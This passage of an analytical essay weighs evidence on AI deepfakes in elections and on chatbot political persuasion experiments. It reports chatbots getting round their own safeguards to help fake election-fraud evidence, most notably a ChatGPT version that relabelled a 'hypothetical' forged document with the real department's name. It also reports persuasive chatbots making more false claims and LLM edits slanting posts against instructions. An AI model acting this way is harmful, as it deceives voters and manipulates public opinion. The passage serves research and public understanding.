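| United States | Election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked | about 6% |

In India, Garimella and Chauchard (2024) examined viral messages from a collection of two million and found fewer than two dozen with AI-generated content. Britain's national institute for AI, the Alan Turing Institute, confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the 2024 British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that these cases meaningfully affected the results, but it did find people using AI to stir up hatred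 of political figures.

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines cases from a database kept by the magazine *WIRED*. It identifies what the AI was used for in each case and estimates what similar content would have cost without it. Schneier's *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* quotes the findings that half of the uses were not deceptive and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to reproduce without AI. However, the database holds only uses that somebody noticed, and people are more likely to notice an obvious parody than a successful fake.

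Older methods accounted for more of the misinformation in the United States than AI did. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* found that many of the viral items it checked were cheapfakes. Donald Trump also repeatedly and falsely claimed that noncitizens were voting, which required no technology, and by October more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizens voting. The best-known AI fake of the campaign was a phone call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the January primary. It had limited impact, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

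### What a low count can show

These counts are strong evidence that the flood of AI fakes many people had predicted for 2024 did not happen. They are much weaker evidence for the argument by the sceptics Simon, Altay and Mercier that AI misinformation would change little even if it became plentiful. It was scarce in 2024, and both sides would expect a small amount to have a small effect, so the elections did not test that argument.

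The counts also provide little information about reach. A fake that ten people saw counts the same as one that a million saw, unless researchers look only at viral material, as the Indian and British researchers did. Fact-checkers choose what to check, and Meta was reporting on its own platforms. All the figures are lower bounds, because nobody can reliably recognise AI-written text, and good AI images can pass as photographs.

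Simon and Altay accept that firm conclusions require much better data, but they argue that mass persuasion would have left traces even in poor data, such as gaps between the polls and the results. However, such gaps would reveal only the effects of fakes released at the last moment. If AI content had gradually moved voters over several months, the polls would have moved with them. Their conclusion that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtler ones is still reasonable, mainly because so few people seem to have seen the material.

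Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake audio clip spread widely in which the leading pro-European candidate appeared to discuss rigging the vote. His pro-Russian rival, Robert Fico, won, and some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake. Nadal and Jančárik (2024), whom Simon and Altay quote, reply that this overlooks real public demand for Fico's message, distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling. Their explanation shows that Fico could have won without the clip, but the clip may still have influenced some voters, and no one has compared similar voters who did and did not hear it. The dispute resembles the one in *American Psychologist*, where public distrust also explains both why people spread a falsehood and what they did next.

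The low counts may also reflect fear of a backlash, which would make them less reassuring. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and others who make such content tend to use AI openly, or to promote their own side, because secret or hostile uses carry legal and reputational risks. It contrasts this with the accounts of Simon and his co-authors and of Kapoor and Narayanan, which it describes as centred on quality, cost and distribution. If fear of a backlash held campaigns back in 2024, their restraint could end when the public gets used to AI, regardless of the demand for misinformation.

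### From 2025 to the US midterms

Campaign operatives in the United States worried in 2024 that voters would punish them for using AI, according to The American Prospect, and that year's fakes were easier to spot, with extra fingers or a single camera angle. In 2025, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025), John Reid, a Republican running for lieutenant governor of Virginia, debated an AI version of his opponent after she declined to debate him in person. She won the election. Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York posted a deepfake advertisement attacking his opponent and soon deleted it.

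By March 2026 a national party organisation was also using deepfakes. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a video from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee in which James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, appears to call radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, though he never filmed the video.

American campaigns were therefore using realistic fakes more openly before the vote of 3 November 2026 than they had in 2024. These reports describe individual advertisements, so they cannot be compared with the 2024 percentages to measure how much the share of AI content rose. They also cannot show whether an advertisement changed anyone's vote, which would take an experiment like the one on Acronym's 2020 advertising, but with a measure of whom people voted for.

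Tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal and policy institute in New York, show how easy it has become to fake evidence of election fraud and similar conspiracies. Lawrence Norden, an author of the center's August 2026 brief, described the tests in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). The researchers asked the main chatbots for a hundred prompts that would produce fake evidence for common election conspiracy theories. Most refused, but Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, supplied them. The researchers then tried the prompts in image and media tools, and every tool turned at least a fair number of them into deceptive material, much of it convincing.

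Safeguards elsewhere were easy to get around. One version of ChatGPT refused to forge a federal document about a cover-up of election fraud, but offered a joke document from a "Department of Hypothetical Security". Another version then removed the fake label and inserted the real department's name. The chatbots were also poor at recognising AI-generated images, including ones they had made.

For the same brief, the researchers also posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and kept pressing the chatbots, but every chatbot disputed every theory. However, a third of the answers contained a factual error, and half contained either an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Norden expects familiar themes to return at each election, which should help the chatbots, but they may do worse on new claims about a particular candidate. The tests show what the tools can do, but they do not measure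 how many people used them to make fakes or what effect the fakes had.

Several experts worry less about people believing fakes than about the indirect effects of fakes. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily says the bigger danger is the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake. Trump had already tried this in 2024, when he falsely said that a photo of a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters was AI-generated. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor points out that a video of a politician behaving badly can lower viewers' opinion of that politician even if they know it is fake. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks that constant vigilance is tiring, and that people may end up assuming content is fake until someone proves otherwise. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they describe the kind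 of indirect effects that Tay and colleagues have in mind. Counting AI items or surveying who believed them would not measure those effects.

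## Whether chatbots escape the limits on persuasion

In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier used only a footnote to discuss chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them. Researchers have since had tens of thousands of people talk with LLMs instructed to change their minds. Compared with the 2024 elections, these experiments are a far more direct test of the claim that people are hard to persuade.

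An advertisement makes the same case to everyone, so it doesn't persuade viewers whose objections it leaves unanswered. A chatbot can answer each person's objections and keep supplying facts for as long as that person keeps typing. Mercier's theory of vigilance allows for this kind of persuasion, because in his view people accept arguments they find good.

### What the experiments found

The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2025. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, using 19 LLMs to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The typical chatbot moved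 opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining every feature that increased persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

Conversation itself accounted for part of this. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and talking with the larger GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but the British experiments were much larger and therefore better able to detect a difference.

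Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned chatbots different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values, to find out what made them persuasive. Telling the chatbots to offer facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

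Post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a finished model behaves, also mattered. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the gain the researchers would expect from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. The researchers also made a small, freely available model as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by having a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. Groups with modest resources can therefore build persuasive chatbots.

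Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers told some models what each participant thought and why, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. On average this increased persuasion by 0.43 points, and no method increased it by a full point.

The more persuasive chatbots also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of producing so many claims, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

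These experiments concerned policies, on which Kalla and Broockman had already found voters easier to move than on candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), David Rand and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the American experiment, which had 2,306 participants according to Nature Asia, support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100. Rand told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but was substantially larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, people who already favoured the candidate hardly moved, while supporters of the opponent moved by about two to four points.

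The shifts in Canada and Poland were much larger, at about ten points, according to Brewminate. One possible reason is that Americans had firmer opinions of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, but the experiments did not test this. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* adds that conversations about policy worked better than conversations about personality, and that about a third of the effect remained after a month. These points on a preference scale do not translate directly into votes. For example, someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 will probably still vote for Trump.

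### Whether truth has an advantage

In their Knight First Amendment Institute paper, Simon and Altay suggested that LLMs might persuade best when the evidence supports their claims. They cited an experiment in which an LLM weakened belief in false conspiracy theories but not in real conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. But they left the question open and noted that LLMs can pick out facts that support a dubious position.

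*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,724 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with GPT-4o, which was told to argue either for or against it. A version with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.7 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard version shifted belief almost as much in both directions, so OpenAI's safeguards had little effect. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

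Truth did have some advantages in these experiments. Belief changes of 40 points or more were twice as common when the model argued against the theory (16% of participants) as when it argued for it (8%). After a second conversation in which the AI corrected its false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. This is consistent with the British finding that fabrication added nothing to persuasion, because a chatbot arguing for an ordinary policy has plenty of true claims to choose from, whereas one arguing that the moon landings were faked does not.

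All the participants had chosen a theory they were unsure about, so they were easier to persuade in either direction than committed believers or sceptics would be. The researchers corrected the falsehoods straight away, as ethics required, so the experiments cannot show how long the new beliefs would have lasted.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Even if chatbots persuade better than advertisements, they might be no better than a capable person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to an AI or a person. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the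 issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

AI beat the ordinary participants by 8.2 points, the tournament's best by 5.6 and the debaters by 4.6. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with AI came to support it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Coaching the debaters with the same AI did not significantly improve their results.

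The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limit cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. However, the experiment also prevented the debaters from pasting in prepared text, which a real campaigner could do.

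In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers. The experiment measured real behaviour, which most persuasion studies don't, though giving away a few pence is much easier than changing one's vote.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on donations when they offered a new bonus about four and a half months later. Kalla and Broockman found similar fading in election campaigns, although 1.9 points is a large effect to remain after a single conversation of about 14 minutes.

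The most awkward result for the sceptics is that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no bearing on whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned just as much when the claims were inaccurate. On Mercier's theory, people's vigilance should screen out some bad information. Here they had little basis for doing so, because they were talking to an unknown partner who made dozens of claims they could not easily check.

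### Paid participants and the cost of reach

The sceptics' main reply is that these experiments skip the hardest part of persuasion, getting people to pay attention. Simon and Altay point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute paper that researchers paid the participants to talk with the chatbots. They quote Chen and colleagues (2025), who concluded that AI can match human persuaders when people have to listen, but that campaigns can currently scale up traditional methods much more easily. To persuade voters by chatbot, a campaign must first find people willing to discuss politics with a chatbot for several minutes.

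Even a persuasive chatbot would change average opinion little if few voters talked with it. If it moved its listeners by ten points but only 2% of voters used it, average opinion would move by 0.2 points, and by less once the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues also question whether people would give chatbots their attention outside a study, but note that participants in the 2025 experiments stayed for seven exchanges on average when they could have left after two without losing their fee. That suggests participants found the conversations engaging, although they had already signed up for a survey.

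In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, an essay for the AI publication Transformer, Simon adds that people will discount chatbots they distrust, as they already do with politicians and news outlets they dislike. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* provides some experimental support. When ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions, it was less persuasive if they had reason to think it was politically biased. Knowing that a message comes from AI may not be enough, since labelling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their effect, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. People seem to resist a chatbot they think is politically opposed to them, so this defence is weakest when a chatbot appears neutral.

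Simon and Altay also address the scenario in the 2023 footnote, in which a chatbot first becomes someone's friend, by comparing it with marriage. Couples tend to agree about politics mostly because people choose partners who already share their views, and there is little evidence that they persuade each other. Simon and Altay ask why an AI companion would change someone's politics if a spouse rarely does. The comparison gives reason to doubt that intimacy alone persuades people, but spouses, unlike chatbots, don't usually make 37 checkable claims in a conversation. The experiments described here all used strangers and short conversations, so the effect of months of companionship is still unknown.

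In his essay, Simon is more concerned about trust. He argues that people may lose faith in governments, parties and news organisations that use AI carelessly, even if the AI persuades nobody. He calls AI's persuasive power "the least of anyone's problems" compared with elected leaders who violate the rule of law. This judgement about priorities would stand even if chatbots proved more persuasive than he expects.

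The argument about reach has held up less well than the argument about trust, because it assumes that someone has to bring chatbots to voters. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, who open its products without any campaign paying for their attention. Surveys that Simon and Altay cite put the share using such tools for news at only 5% in 2024 and 7% in 2025. But a person who asks a chatbot about a tax, a vaccine or a war may get a politically important answer without thinking of it as news.

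Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. These groups still bear the cost of reaching people, but a company whose chatbot people already consult does not. A lot therefore depends on who controls what that chatbot tells them.

### Who controls what the chatbot says

In the Knight First Amendment Institute paper, Simon and Altay doubt that outsiders could take over a major chatbot, and they had seen no AI company offer political parties a way to target its users. But they cannot rule out that the companies themselves would manipulate users, either to please politicians or to serve their own politics. Simon and Altay expect regulation and people's other sources of information to limit the damage. They also think all but the subtlest attempts would be exposed and provoke a backlash.

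The exception for subtle attempts is important. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* that LLMs editing social media posts on contested topics consistently changed the direction of the posts, even when instructed to preserve their meaning. This kind of slant can arise without the company planning it, and users who see only the edited post can't compare it with the original.

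On the other hand, the large effects in the persuasion experiments came from chatbots that argued for one side as hard as they could. Users and journalists would probably notice such one-sided arguments. A slant mild enough to escape notice would probably change each person's views much less, although it could reach far more people, and reach them repeatedly. Nobody has yet measured whether the effects of many such conversations add up or fade from one to the next.

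Governments could also control what chatbots say. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a political science preprint from May 2026, broadly supports the sceptics. It forecasts that most people will keep consuming little political news, that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale. Yet it counts state control over AI development among the most important risks, because a regime could build its preferred account of events into the technology. The safeguards that sceptics usually cite, such as a competitive press and the threat of public backlash, are weakest in the countries where this is most likely.

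Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the same few models, the companies that make them could still give some campaigns an advantage by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

### Williams's case that chatbots favour experts

Williams is more hopeful about the same concentration of influence. In his essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" (3 March 2026), he argues that social media shifted influence from experts to the public, with all its biases, and that LLMs are shifting it back. He calls LLMs a "technocratising force" in a passage quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026).

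Williams argues that because AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone, partisan or false answers make their chatbots worse products and expose the companies to legal and reputational risks. Social media companies, by contrast, profit from whatever holds attention. He also thinks chatbots explain expert opinion better than experts do. They can address a person's particular doubts about vaccines without getting tired or condescending, so people can change their minds without losing face.

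In the essay, he expects chatbots to be persuasive enough to move public opinion towards the experts, which is in tension with his 2024 argument that political persuasion is extremely hard. If chatbots can do that, one with different instructions could move opinion in other directions, as Costello and colleagues showed with conspiracy theories. His forecast therefore depends on the companies' incentives, and his own theory of a market for rationalisations gives a reason to doubt that those incentives favour expert opinion. If people will pay pundits to justify what they want to believe, some will pay for a chatbot that does the same.

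Roper, a South African columnist, objects that LLMs put new corporate gatekeepers in charge who are less interested than most media houses in challenging the powerful. He adds that LLMs absorb prejudices from their training data and do not always reflect expert consensus. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) cites survey-based evidence for Williams's view, but also reports of "AI psychosis", in which heavy chatbot use appears to feed a person's delusions.

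The economist Lionel Page argues in *Power to the laypeople!* (2026) that AI will weaken experts' hold over knowledge. He gives the example of Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 and relied on his status to dismiss doubts. Page and Williams could both be right, since a patient who checks a famous doctor's claim with a chatbot may end up closer to the scientific consensus while deferring less to the doctor. Williams builds on an argument by the former Vox writer Dylan Matthews that LLMs bring people's senses of reality closer together, according to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage of a decade*. This convergence would be less welcome where the experts are wrong, because a shared source of expert opinion would spread their mistakes more widely.

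### Personalisation and quality since 2023

The 2023 claim that personalisation would add little has held up, at least for messages built on personal data. In the British experiments, giving the chatbot extra information about the participant added only 0.43 points. But with or without that information, the chatbot could respond to whatever the participant typed. Answering a person's own objections is also a kind of personalisation, and the advantage of conversation over a fixed message suggests that it matters more than knowing the person's age or party.

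The claim about quality needs more revision. Simon, Altay and Mercier were thinking mainly of more realistic images and more polished text, and the chatbot experiments give no reason to think a sharper fake photograph changes more minds. In conversation, however, a better supply of apparent evidence changes minds, and people are poor at noticing when some of it is false. The 2023 view remains plausible for content people glimpse in a feed, but it no longer holds for a chatbot someone has chosen to consult.
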